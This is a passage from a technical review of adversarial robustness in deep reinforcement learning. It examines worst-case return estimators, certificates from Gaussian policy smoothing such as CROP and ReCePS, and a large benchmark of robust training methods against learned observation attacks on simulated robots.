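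Even when the probabilities do sum to 1, they may describe the wrong attack. Return to the two roads, where the left road leads to a junction with a correct turn worth 10 and a wrong turn worth 0, and the right road is worth 5. Suppose the agent goes left 60% of the time, which perturbations can change to anything between 40% and 80%. At the junction it turns correctly 90% of the time, which they can reduce to 10%. With correct observations, going left is worth 9, so it has a positive advantage and Advis lowers its probability to 40%. Advis also lowers the probability of the correct turn to 10%, and its estimate converges to

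$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 5 = 3.4$$

The worst adversary would send the agent left as often as possible, for a value of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8$. Multiplying the ratios accounts for a run of bad actions becoming more likely, but the advantages used to classify actions as good or bad come from unattacked episodes. The critic of Liang and colleagues estimates values with later observations also under attack, so it would value the left road at 1, and going left would count as the bad action.

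Noise in the advantages causes another error, which lowers the estimate. PPO estimates the advantages from the same episodes, so an action followed by bad luck may look bad and gain weight, along with the poor return it did not cause. Loose output bounds make the assumed attack stronger than any real one. While training agents with a related method, Andam and colleagues found that convex relaxation gave a far larger maximum change in the policy than a ten-step gradient search did, although the search may have missed the true maximum.

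The estimate can therefore be above or below the worst-case value. With unlimited data, the weighted version gave 13.6 instead of 15 in the three-action task and 3.4 instead of 1.8 on the two roads.

To get an upper estimate of the worst-case value from recorded data, a tester could choose one attack and use its actual probabilities, $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, which sum to 1. The ordinary estimator is then unbiased for the return under that attack, and that return is at least the worst-case value. An inequality from Metelli and colleagues gives the margin to add for sampling error. For 1,000 episodes of 50 steps and a constant shift of 0.1 in one motor, the margin at 95% confidence is 37% of the largest possible return. For much longer episodes, it exceeds the whole range of returns.

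### Which estimators and losses trained better agents

An estimate with these errors can still be useful in training, where it only has to change the policy in the right direction. In Andam and colleagues' main comparison, agents trained with Advis earned higher returns under the strongest learned attacks than agents trained with any of five other methods, on all three robots.

They also trained agents with different estimators and tested them against learned adversaries. The weighted and weighted per-decision estimators generally produced more robust agents than the per-decision one, especially when measured by average return under only the few most damaging adversaries. The weighted per-decision results varied least. The advantage of weighting fits the three-action example, where the weighted estimators came close to the worst-case value and the per-decision estimate was far above any possible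 return. But the tests measured the agents' robustness, not the accuracy of the estimates.

Advis can turn the estimate $\hat{J}$ into a training loss in three ways, where $J$ is the natural return. The table shows each loss for a natural return of 3,000 and two possible estimates:

| Loss to minimise | Estimate 2,600 | Estimate 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| $-\hat{J}$ | −2,600 | −3,200 |
| $(J-\hat{J})^2$ | 160,000 | 40,000 |
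| $\max(0,\, J-\hat{J})$ | 400 | 0 |

An estimate above the natural return cannot be a correct worst-case value, but such estimates can occur, particularly early in training when the agent is still exploring. The squared loss penalises the agent for them. The last loss does not, which avoids a misleading penalty but also lets an inflated estimate switch off the robustness training altogether. None of the three losses was best in every environment, so Andam and colleagues recommend choosing the loss for each task.

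## Certificates from Gaussian smoothing

Advis has to guess how an attack would change the probability of each recorded episode. A smoothed policy adds Gaussian noise to its own observations, which limits how much any attack can change those probabilities, so no guess is needed. Rollouts (episodes run without an attacker) are then enough to calculate a certificate, which is a lower bound on the return under every attack within the budget. The noise is part of the policy and stays on after deployment, unlike the Gaussian draws used to search for bad observations.

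### Why noise limits the damage

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The true sensor reading is 0, and the agent picks the correct door if the reading it receives is below 1.28. Without an attack it is always right, but an attacker who can shift the reading by 1.3 can make it always wrong.

Suppose the agent now adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reading before it decides. Its chance of picking the correct door then falls gradually instead of abruptly as the attacker shifts the reading further, from 90% without an attack to 61% for a shift of 1 and 49% for a shift of 1.3.

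Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the observation at every step. Let $p$ be the probability that the return of a whole episode reaches some threshold without an attack, and let $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ep}}$ be an $\ell_2$ budget for the whole episode. Under any attack within that budget,

$$\Pr(\text{return reaches the threshold}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{ep}}}{\sigma}\right)$$

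where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The table shows the guaranteed probability for two values of $p$.

| Budget divided by noise | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.250 |

The formula doesn't depend on the network, the number of coordinates or the rules of the environment. In the door example, the attacker achieves exactly the guaranteed value, 0.611 for a shift of 1. Kumar and colleagues use a one-step task of this kind to prove that no better formula exists without further assumptions about the task.

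### Confidence intervals for rollouts

The probability $p$ has to come from rollouts, and a success rate of 90% in a finite sample doesn't prove that the true probability is 90%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe margin to subtract. For $n$ rollouts and a confidence of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 rollouts and 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.015. A measured rate of 0.9 then counts as 0.885, and the guarantee for a budget equal to the noise falls from 0.611 to 0.579. With 1,000 rollouts, the margin is 0.048 and the guarantee is 0.518.

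The choice of confidence interval matters most when failures are rare. If all 10,000 rollouts reach the threshold, Hoeffding's inequality still gives only $p = 0.985$, while the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives 0.9995. At a budget of three times the noise, the resulting guarantee is 20% with Hoeffding's inequality and 62% with Clopper–Pearson.

### When the attacker adapts

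The attacker of the door agent chooses one shift, but over an episode an attacker chooses many, and the later ones can depend on how the earlier noise turned out. In Pong, for example, an attacker can use its remaining budget while the agent's paddle is out of position because of the noise, but save it if the paddle moves correctly. Because the shifts depend on the noise, the attacked observations of an episode, taken together, no longer follow the original Gaussian moved by a fixed amount. The proof that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave for image classifiers in 2019 relies on the shift being fixed.

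Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula holds anyway. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by choosing its shifts at random. They then find the worst case using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart. For a given $p$, the guarantee is weakest when the successful episodes are those that the attack makes least likely relative to their probability without the attack.

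The last part of the proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian, and the least favourable probability depends only on the total length of the remaining shifts, not on their direction or timing. The proof can therefore merge the last two shifts into one of the same total length, then merge that one with the shift before it, and so on until the whole budget is on a single coordinate of the first observation, which is the case in the door example.

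The proof considers an attack that uses the whole perturbation budget on the first frame only because its worst case is at least as bad as anything an adaptive attacker can achieve. In a real game, this would usually be a poor attack. The proof holds even if the attacker knows all the earlier noise, but the attacker must choose each shift before the agent draws the noise for that step, since it could otherwise cancel the noise.

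### From thresholds to the expected return

A smoothed policy's worst-case value is an expected return, whereas the formula gives a lower bound on the probability that the return reaches a given threshold. If returns are never negative, the expected return is the integral of these probabilities over all thresholds, so integrating the lower bounds gives a lower bound on the expected return.

For example, suppose a policy earns a return of 0, 100 or 200. It earns at least 100 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.8, so its expected return is 175. If the perturbation budget equals the standard deviation of the noise, these probabilities are guaranteed to stay at or above 0.741 and 0.437, and the certificate is $100 \times (0.741 + 0.437)$, or about 118.

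The confidence margins now have to hold at every level at once. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives one margin for all levels, about 0.014 for 10,000 rollouts at 95% confidence. For Cartpole, a pole-balancing task in which the agent earns 1 for each step it survives, up to 200 steps, they instead used a separate Clopper–Pearson interval for each step. They set each interval at 99.975% confidence so that all 200 hold together with 95% confidence, and got slightly better certificates.

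They tested the method on Cartpole, one round of Pong, 250 steps of Freeway, and a variant of MountainCar in which the agent earns 1 if it reaches the top. Each certificate used 10,000 episodes. At the reported times per episode, running them takes 22 to 33 minutes for Cartpole, depending on the noise, and 3.8 hours for Freeway. Training one Freeway agent takes 14.2 hours. The smoothed agent needs one pass through its network per step, like an ordinary agent.

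On Pong and Cartpole, the certificates of the smoothed agents were higher than the returns of ordinary agents under one particular attack, so no attack within the budget could reduce the smoothed agents' returns to that level. Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging over 128 noise draws to choose each perturbation, and the returns stayed well above the certificates. Either the certificates are loose or the attack was weak, but the experiment doesn't show which. A smoothed agent is hard to attack because its next action depends on a noise draw that the attacker hasn't seen.

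### CROP's bounds for per-step budgets

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. Taken together as one vector, the shifts in an episode therefore have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$. CROP's global smoothing treats the episode's return as a function of this vector and smooths that function with noise, which gives two lower bounds on the return.

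The expectation bound uses a Lipschitz constant. If returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the expected return of the smoothed policy under attack is at least

$$\text{average return without attack} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\;\epsilon\sqrt{T}$$

For a game that the agent wins 90% of the time, with $\epsilon\sqrt{T} = \sigma$, this guarantees a winning rate of 10%, compared with 61% from the formula of Kumar and colleagues. Part of the gap is avoidable, because the constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, is twice as large as necessary. The probability guaranteed by the formula of Kumar and colleagues falls by at most 0.40 for each additional $\sigma$ of budget.

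The percentile bound is much tighter. It guarantees that the $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the $p'$-th percentile without one, where

$$p' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

If $\epsilon\sqrt{T} = \sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 15.9th percentile of the ordinary returns. With 10,000 rollouts sorted from worst to best, that percentile is about the 1,590th return, or roughly the 1,500th after allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence. Wu and colleagues treat the shifts as a fixed sequence, but the percentile bound also follows from the formula of Kumar and colleagues, so it holds for attackers who adapt.

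However, a guarantee on the median return is not a lower bound on the worst-case value, because the median can be high even when a policy loses heavily in a minority of episodes. For example, a policy that earns 100 in 60% of episodes and loses 1,000 in the rest has a median return of 100 but an expected return of −340.

### Local smoothing and the tree search

CROP's local smoothing works on one decision at a time. It averages the $Q$ network's output over many noisy copies of the observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. To certify the choice, Wu and colleagues rescale the averages so that 0 is the lowest value the network can output and 1 the highest. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the rescaled averages of the best and second-best actions, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

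$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

can change the action. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this certified radius is 0.029. The network's true output range is unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a large set of states and clip any output that falls outside. An estimate that is too wide pushes the averages together and shrinks the radius. If the range were twice as wide, with the same midpoint, the averages would become 0.65 and 0.55 and the radius would be 0.013.

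These averages have sampling errors too. By Hoeffding's inequality, separating two averages that differ by 0.03 of the range takes about 10,000 noise draws per state. Certifying every action in one 250-step run at that precision would take 2.5 million passes through the network. The deployed agent must also average over many draws at every step, which policy smoothing does not require.

If the budget is smaller than the radius in every state of a run, the attacker can't change any action. In a deterministic environment, the return then stays the same. For larger budgets, CROP searches a tree of possible runs. Each state has a series of radii, the first for the second-best action, the next for the third-best, and so on, and an action becomes possible only when the budget reaches its radius. The search works as follows:

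1. Run the agent without an attack and record its return, which is the lower bound for a budget of zero.
2. At every state visited, put the radii of the other actions into a queue, smallest first.
3. Raise the budget to the smallest radius in the queue and follow every new run that becomes possible, adding the radii of any new states to the queue.
4. Record the lowest return among all the runs found so far, and go back to step 3.

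The search gives a lower bound for each budget up to a chosen limit. The bound covers every possible sequence of actions, so it holds for attackers who adapt, and it needs no conversion by $\sqrt{T}$. But the number of runs can grow exponentially, as in RADIAL's exhaustive search. Wu and colleagues reduce this number by pruning and by storing results for states already visited. The search also requires a deterministic environment. Each confidence margin covers only one state, so a search through thousands of states needs much stricter margins for the final bound to hold with 99% confidence.

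Wu and colleagues applied these methods to agents trained in nine different ways. RADIAL agents had the highest certificates on Freeway, and agents trained with the 2020 penalty on changed actions (computed by convex relaxation) had the highest on Pong. For some agents, the tree search's lower bound equalled the return under a gradient attack over a wide range of budgets, so both give the smoothed policy's exact worst-case value at those budgets, apart from the small chance that a confidence margin fails. Other agents did equally well under the attack but had very different certificates. On Pong, the search gave a non-zero bound only for small budgets and little noise.

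### Comparing distributions of episodes

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the expected return directly, without using thresholds. An attack within the budget can move the distribution of episodes only a limited distance from the distribution without an attack. ReCePS finds the lowest expected return among all distributions within that distance. This is a relaxation, because many of those distributions could not be produced by any attack, so the result is a lower bound on the expected return under attack.

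The distance is an f-divergence, $D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(dQ/dP)]$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. With a limit $\epsilon_D$ on the divergence, the search over distributions reduces to a search over two numbers, $\nu$ and $\eta$:

$$\max_{\nu>0,\;\eta}\;\; \nu\left(\eta - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[f^*\!\left(\eta + \epsilon_D - \frac{G(\tau)}{\nu}\right)\right]\right)$$

Here $G(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$, and $f^*(y) = \max_x\,(xy - f(x))$. The expectation is over episodes without an attack, so ordinary rollouts can estimate it. The program first finds good values of $\nu$ and $\eta$ from 1,000 rollouts, then evaluates the formula on 10,000 new ones and subtracts a Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence. Poor values of $\nu$ and $\eta$ make the bound looser but not invalid. Once the rollouts are available, computing the bound for each additional budget takes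 between 0.016 and 0.03 seconds.

Li and colleagues prove that smoothing limits the total variation distance to $2\Phi(\epsilon_{\mathrm{ep}}/2\sigma) - 1$, which is 0.383 when the budget $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ep}}$ equals the noise standard deviation $\sigma$. In the relaxed problem, the worst distribution within this distance moves 38.3% of the probability from the best episodes to the worst. An agent that wins 90% of its games is therefore guaranteed to win at least 51.7%.

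For $\ell_2$ budgets, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence instead. It has an adjustable parameter $\lambda$ and guarantees, for any event, that

$$Q(\text{event}) \;\le\; \lambda\, P(\text{event}) + D_\lambda$$

where smoothing determines the limit $D_\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the total variation bound. With $\lambda = 2.19$, $D_\lambda$ is 0.170, so the probability of losing is at most $2.19 \times 0.1 + 0.170 = 0.389$. The guaranteed winning rate is again 61.1%, the same as from the formula of Kumar and colleagues.

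Mu and colleagues argue that their bound is always at least as tight as the threshold method's, and in their experiments it was tighter at larger budgets, especially on Freeway. But with unlimited rollouts and every possible threshold, it cannot be tighter. For any distribution of returns, one can build a one-step task like the door example in which an attack lowers the expected return to exactly the value the threshold method guarantees, so no valid bound based only on that distribution can be higher. The advantage in the experiments must therefore come from the choice of thresholds or from how the two methods handle a finite sample.

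Both divergences let the attack move probability to the episodes with the lowest return, so the calculation depends on how low a return can be. The published algorithm appears to use the lowest return in the sample, which casts doubt on the guarantee because the sample can miss lower ones. An outcome with a probability of 0.00046 has a 1% chance of not appearing in 10,000 rollouts, and an attack with a budget of three times the noise can raise its probability to 38%. Using the lowest return that the environment's rules allow would be safe, but it would lower the certificate.

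### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An expected return treats a reliable policy and an erratic one with the same average as equally good. In 2026, Li and colleagues extended ReCePS to an objective that penalises variation, the exponential utility:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[G], \qquad \beta < 0$$

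The approximation holds for small $\beta$, and a more negative $\beta$ means more risk aversion. Suppose a policy earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is 9, but with $\beta = -0.6$ its utility is only 3.8. If the attack budget equals the noise level, an attack can lower the expected return to 6.1 and the utility to 1.6. Because the utility is never above the expected return, a certified lower bound on the utility is also a lower bound on the worst-case value, though often a very loose one.

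The method replaces each rollout's return $G$ with $e^{\beta G}$, solves the same kind of two-variable problem, and converts the result back. To calculate the distance between distributions, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. This alone would leave out attacks on later steps. For the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets used in the experiments, the lemma of Kumar and colleagues covers those attacks, because it shows that no adaptive attack can move the distribution further than a single shift of the first observation that uses the full budget.

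Li and colleagues ran experiments on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a maintenance problem, with noise of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. They trained policies with different values of $\beta$ and certified each one under both risk-neutral and risk-averse objectives. Risk-averse training generally raised the certificates, even for the ordinary expected return, but only up to a point. In Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as the $\beta$ used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then dropped at −0.8. The other tasks showed the same rise and fall.

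The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine's wear is measured from 0 to 10, and the agent can repair it for 2 at any time but must pay 5 once wear reaches 9. The best policy repairs the machine when its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. A badly worn machine is then further above the threshold, so a false reading is less likely to prevent the repair. If the threshold is too low, the agent pays for unnecessary repairs.

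Risk aversion helped most at large budgets, but some of those budgets are so large that rollouts provide little information about them. In Lunar Lander the budgets go up to 1, or 20 times the noise. An attack of that size can make almost any outcome likely, however rare it is in the rollouts, so a valid certificate can hardly exceed the lowest return that the noise could cause. If the certificates use the lowest sampled return, as ReCePS appears to, the differences between policies at the largest budgets mostly reflect the worst episode in each sample. Risk-averse training would probably improve that episode whether or not it makes the policy more robust to attack.

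### Converting budgets and choosing the noise

All these guarantees hold only for the smoothed policy, so a tester who wants to use one has to deploy the noise as well.

More noise protects against larger perturbations but lowers the return. If the door agent doubles its noise from 1 to 2, its success rate without an attack falls from 90% to 74%. Doubling the noise also lowers the success rate under a shift of 1, from 61% to 56%, but raises it under a shift of 2, from 24% to 36%. The best noise level depends on the budget and the task. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Freeway agents tolerated noise of up to 1.0, while the suitable range for Pong was 0.01 to 0.03.

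Most of the robot and Atari attacks in the literature have a per-step $\ell_\infty$ budget. A shift of up to $\epsilon$ in each of $d$ coordinates at each of $T$ steps has a total $\ell_2$ length of at most

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{ep}} = \epsilon\sqrt{dT}$$

For HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, 17 coordinates and 1,000 steps, that is about 19.6. The last column of the table gives the noise at which, if all 10,000 rollouts reach a threshold, the Clopper–Pearson interval at 99% confidence guarantees a 50% chance of reaching it under attack. The Freeway row counts one new 84 by 84 image per step.

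| Task | Per-step $\ell_\infty$ budget | Coordinates | Steps | Whole-episode $\ell_2$ budget | Noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 11 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 17 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.9 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 111 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 15.1 |
| Freeway | 1/255 | 7,056 | 250 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The robots' coordinates are rescaled to typically vary by about 1, so noise of 5.9 would obscure nearly everything HalfCheetah observes. A policy with that much noise could hardly walk, so it would not reach a useful threshold in every rollout. With noise of 0.3 and a whole-episode budget of 0.3, HalfCheetah's certificate would cover only per-step $\ell_\infty$ shifts of up to 0.0023.

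The conversion is valid but conservative, because the certificate must also cover a much stronger attacker. A whole-episode budget of 19.6 lets the attacker shift a single observation by 19.6, while the original budget limits the shift in each observation to a length of 0.62.

Useful certificates are harder to get for long episodes, even when the budget applies to the whole episode. Kumar and colleagues got them for one round of Pong but not for a full game, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals. The formula allows for one early shift ruining every later reward. In Pong, each round is almost a fresh start, so an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds to do equal damage in every round, but the noise that the agent can tolerate doesn't grow with the length of the game.

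## How the estimates fare against thousands of attacks

Certifying a walking robot's policy at the usual perturbation budgets requires more noise than the policy can tolerate, so attacks remain the main way to test such policies. Most earlier papers used between 30 and about 200 learned adversaries per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 when they compared Advis, their method of reweighting recorded episodes, with five older training methods. The comparison measures the robustness of the trained agents, not the accuracy of the estimates used to train them.

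### The agents and their attackers

The older methods are SA-Reg (the 2020 penalty on changed actions), Radial, WocaR-RL, and alternating training with SA-RL adversaries (SA-ATLA) or PA-AD adversaries (PA-ATLA). All six methods trained PPO agents with the same small network for 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

All three attacks in the test have to train a network first, so their strength depends on settings such as learning rates. Andam and colleagues tried every combination in a fixed grid:

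| Attack | Combinations of settings | Attackers per agent | CPU-hours per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |

Judging by the numbers, each combination had three training runs. Andam and colleagues used the same attackers in a companion paper, and the CPU-hours reported there add up to 1,382 per agent, or 8,292 for six agents on one robot. Training all the attackers for one agent takes about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as training the agent itself.

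### The lowest returns

Each attacker faced the agent for 1,000 episodes. The reported return is the interquartile mean, which is the average over the middle half of episodes ranked by return. The table gives each agent's natural return and its lowest return under any attacker, with standard deviations across episodes.

| Method | HalfCheetah, natural | HalfCheetah, lowest | Hopper, natural | Hopper, lowest | Walker2d, natural | Walker2d, lowest |
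|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 ± 36 | 3,796 ± 92 | 3,555 ± 5 | 1,129 ± 917 | 6,129 ± 883 | 401 ± 2,097 |
| Radial | 4,054 ± 522 | 4,028 ± 533 | 3,487 ± 76 | 859 ± 52 | 3,114 ± 188 | 543 ± 658 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 ± 794 | 343 ± 470 | 3,261 ± 2 | 869 ± 52 | 6,132 ± 344 | 222 ± 1,862 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 ± 735 | 1,934 ± 1,098 | 3,106 ± 3 | 615 ± 71 | 5,781 ± 127 | 1,624 ± 1,286 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 ± 412 | −89 ± 162 | 3,317 ± 1 | 596 ± 499 | 6,403 ± 294 | 185 ± 1,907 |
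| Advis | 4,781 ± 183 | 4,111 ± 729 | 2,600 ± 413 | 1,569 ± 267 | 4,627 ± 907 | 2,155 ± 1,463 |

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three robots, although it led Radial by only 83 on HalfCheetah. It also had the lowest natural return of the six methods on Hopper. WocaR-RL had the highest natural return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the lowest return under attack on every robot.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods that only make a policy's actions less sensitive fail against strong attacks because they ignore long-term reward. SA-Reg's loss of 93% of its natural return on Walker2d fits this account. The HalfCheetah results do not fit it, because SA-Reg lost 23% and Radial less than 1%, while the three older methods that do consider later steps lost more than half.

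The large standard deviations on Walker2d mean that an attack often ruined most episodes but barely affected others. For example, if WocaR-RL's agent earned its natural return in about a tenth of the episodes and 185 in the rest, the standard deviation would be about 1,900, as in the table, and the ordinary mean would be about 840. The worst-case value is an expected return, so the ordinary mean would be a valid upper estimate of it, apart from sampling error, but the interquartile mean of 185 is not.

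### Why one kind of attack is not enough

The ranking of two agents can depend on which attack the tester chooses, as the returns on Walker2d show:

| Agent | PA-AD | SA-RL | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 3,737 | 4,701 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 3,620 | 2,155 | 3,190 |

PA-ATLA looks better than Advis under PA-AD attacks, and its return is more than twice as high under SA-RL. Only Robust Sarsa reveals its weakness, bringing its lowest return below that of Advis. PA-ATLA was trained against PA-AD adversaries, so it may have adapted to that kind of attack.

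PA-AD used two thirds of the computing time but found the lowest return for only one of the 18 agents. Robust Sarsa, which used the least computing time, found it for ten, and SA-RL for seven. This is surprising because PA-AD had been the strongest attack in most earlier tests on robots. The published appendix gives a formula for PA-AD's search that leaves out the director's target action, but this is more likely a misprint than a sign of a coding error that could explain the result. The main text includes the target, and PA-AD's results varied widely with the director's settings, which would be unlikely if the code left out the target.

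### Why strong attack settings do not transfer

Testing would take much less computation if the attacker settings that broke one agent also broke the next. To check this, Andam and colleagues attacked agents from the six training methods with 432 PA-AD attackers each, one per combination of settings. They listed the strongest 5% of combinations for each agent, about 22, and compared the lists using the Jaccard similarity, the number of entries that two lists share divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. The similarities were low, so the best settings against one agent were mostly not the best against another.

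A likely reason is that the agent is part of the environment in which the adversary learns. Agents respond differently to the same false observation, which changes the adversary's rewards and the states it reaches. A learning rate that suits training against one agent may therefore be too high or too low for another.

Chance may also have reduced the overlap, because each combination had only one training run and reinforcement learning results vary between runs. Comparing two sets of runs against the same agent would measure this effect. Whatever the cause, a tester who reuses settings from another agent is likely to miss the strongest attacks and overestimate robustness.

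### Averages and the worst few per cent

Averaging an agent's returns over hundreds of attackers can hide severe failures. Suppose agent A earns 4,500 under 422 of 432 attackers and nothing under the other ten, while agent B earns 4,000 under all of them. A has the higher mean and median, but anyone who finds one of the ten harmful attacks can reduce its return to zero. When Andam and colleagues compared five real agents, the mean and median both ranked an agent with catastrophic failures first, ahead of one that had none.

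They therefore also report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the returns over only the most damaging attackers. For the two imaginary agents it gives:

| Attackers included | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 0 | 4,000 |
| Worst 5% | 2,417 | 4,000 |
| Worst 10% | 3,458 | 4,000 |
| Worst 25% | 4,083 | 4,000 |
| All | 4,396 | 4,000 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis had the highest CVaR at every level from 1% to 10%. On Walker2d, Advis beat SA-Reg up to about the 2% level, but SA-Reg did better at higher levels, where the average includes more attackers. So SA-Reg's worst failures on Walker2d came from a small share of the attackers.

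CVaR depends less than the minimum on a single attacker, whose low result may partly be luck. It also shows whether a weakness is easy to find. But it can never be below the minimum, so it is a looser estimate of the worst-case value, and it depends on which attackers the tester includes. Adding another 432 attackers that leave A's return at 4,500 would raise A's 5% CVaR from 2,417 to 3,458, although the agent would be no safer and its minimum would still be zero.

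### Grid search and random search

Trying every combination in a grid takes a lot of computation, so Andam and colleagues also drew settings at random from the same ranges. They ran random searches with 7, 14, 28 and 56 Robust Sarsa attackers against PA-ATLA agents. None of these found a stronger attack than the grid search did, but the larger ones came closer.

A simple calculation suggests why. If 5% of all settings produce strong attacks, seven random draws have a 30% chance of including at least one, and 56 draws have a 94% chance. If only 1% do, the chances are 7% and 43%. If each draw takes as much CPU time as the average Robust Sarsa attacker, 56 draws take about 22 CPU-hours, compared with 172 for the grid. Random search may therefore be good enough for discarding weak agents early. The grid had many more attackers, so the experiment does not show that a grid is better for the same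 amount of computation. The experiment also covers only one type of attack and one training method.

### Training time

Andam and colleagues measured these training times on HalfCheetah, in hours:

| Method | Total | Collecting data | Optimising networks | Computing output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.92 | – |
| Advis | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Advis, similar batch size | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
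| SA-Reg | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Radial | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| SA-ATLA | 2.53 | 0.77 | 1.73 | – |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 1.73 | – |

Advis took less time than ordinary PPO, even though it adds work to PPO's updates, because it collected data from five copies of the environment in parallel and so worked with larger batches. The other robust methods used two copies. With batches close to theirs in size, Advis took 1.67 hours, still 24% less than SA-Reg, the next fastest robust method.

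### How far to trust the ranking

Andam and colleagues designed one of the six methods, wrote the code for all of them and ran the tests. They searched for good training settings for every method, then reported the agent that did best against the full set of attackers. Choosing the best agent raises the reported returns somewhat, and a method with more settings has more chances of a good result. Advis had at least 90 combinations of settings, while SA-Reg and Radial had at most 72. Advis also trained with larger batches and higher learning rates, which may have affected its robustness as well as its speed.

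The two alternating methods may have been at a disadvantage because their agents trained for 2 million steps here, compared with 5 million on these robots in the original papers. Training did not converge for ACoE, the method that estimates the loss from an attack, so the comparison provides no evidence about it.

Smaller follow-up tests with Robust Sarsa gave mixed support. When the agents learned with A3C, another reinforcement learning algorithm, Advis beat SA-Reg and Radial on all three robots, but its lead over SA-Reg on Hopper was only 4 points (996 against 992). With PPO, its lead over SA-Reg also shrank at larger budgets, falling on Hopper from 250 points at a budget of 0.075 to 37 at 0.1. On Walker2d, doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the Advis agent's return from 3,190 to 910, though it stayed ahead of both rivals.

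The most important limitation is that Andam and colleagues tested each method on its own. Earlier papers often added the SA-Reg penalty to other methods, and in the companion paper Andam and colleagues did the same. These are the lowest returns under the same 2,328 attackers:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advis alone | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| Radial with the penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
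| WocaR-RL with the penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

With the penalty, both older methods beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The companion paper also introduces methods that adjust the penalty's weight during training, and the best of these reached 4,802 on HalfCheetah and 4,644 on Walker2d. Advis kept its lead only on Hopper. Advis might also improve with the penalty, but neither paper reports that combination.

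Combining the penalty with WocaR-RL can help much more than using either alone. On Walker2d, the return under attack was 401 with the penalty alone, 185 with WocaR-RL alone, and 4,444 with both. Andam and colleagues prove a bound on the loss an attack can cause. The bound includes both WocaR-RL's training objective and the penalty, which gives a reason for combining them. But like the other bounds based on changes in action probabilities, it is far too loose to predict how much the combination will help.

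### Errors in inherited code

SA-ATLA's code extends SA-Reg's, and WocaR-RL's extends SA-ATLA's. Andam and colleagues found an error in SA-Reg's code that later projects inherited. The error affects the version of the penalty that uses Langevin dynamics, a search that needs noise to leave its starting point. The code made the noise far too small early in training, when the perturbation budget is still low, so the search hardly moved and the penalty had little effect.

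They also found that some published code did not match its paper. Radial's code uses a different training loss, and WocaR-RL's omits the state weights on the penalty. For their comparison, they rewrote all the methods in a new library, advrl. This removes the known errors, but it means they tested their own versions of the older methods rather than the original agents.

### Why WocaR-RL did so much worse

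The original WocaR-RL agents of Liang and colleagues had lowest returns of 4,269 on HalfCheetah (compared with −89 in the new tests), 2,390 on Hopper (compared with 596) and 2,722 on Walker2d (compared with 185).

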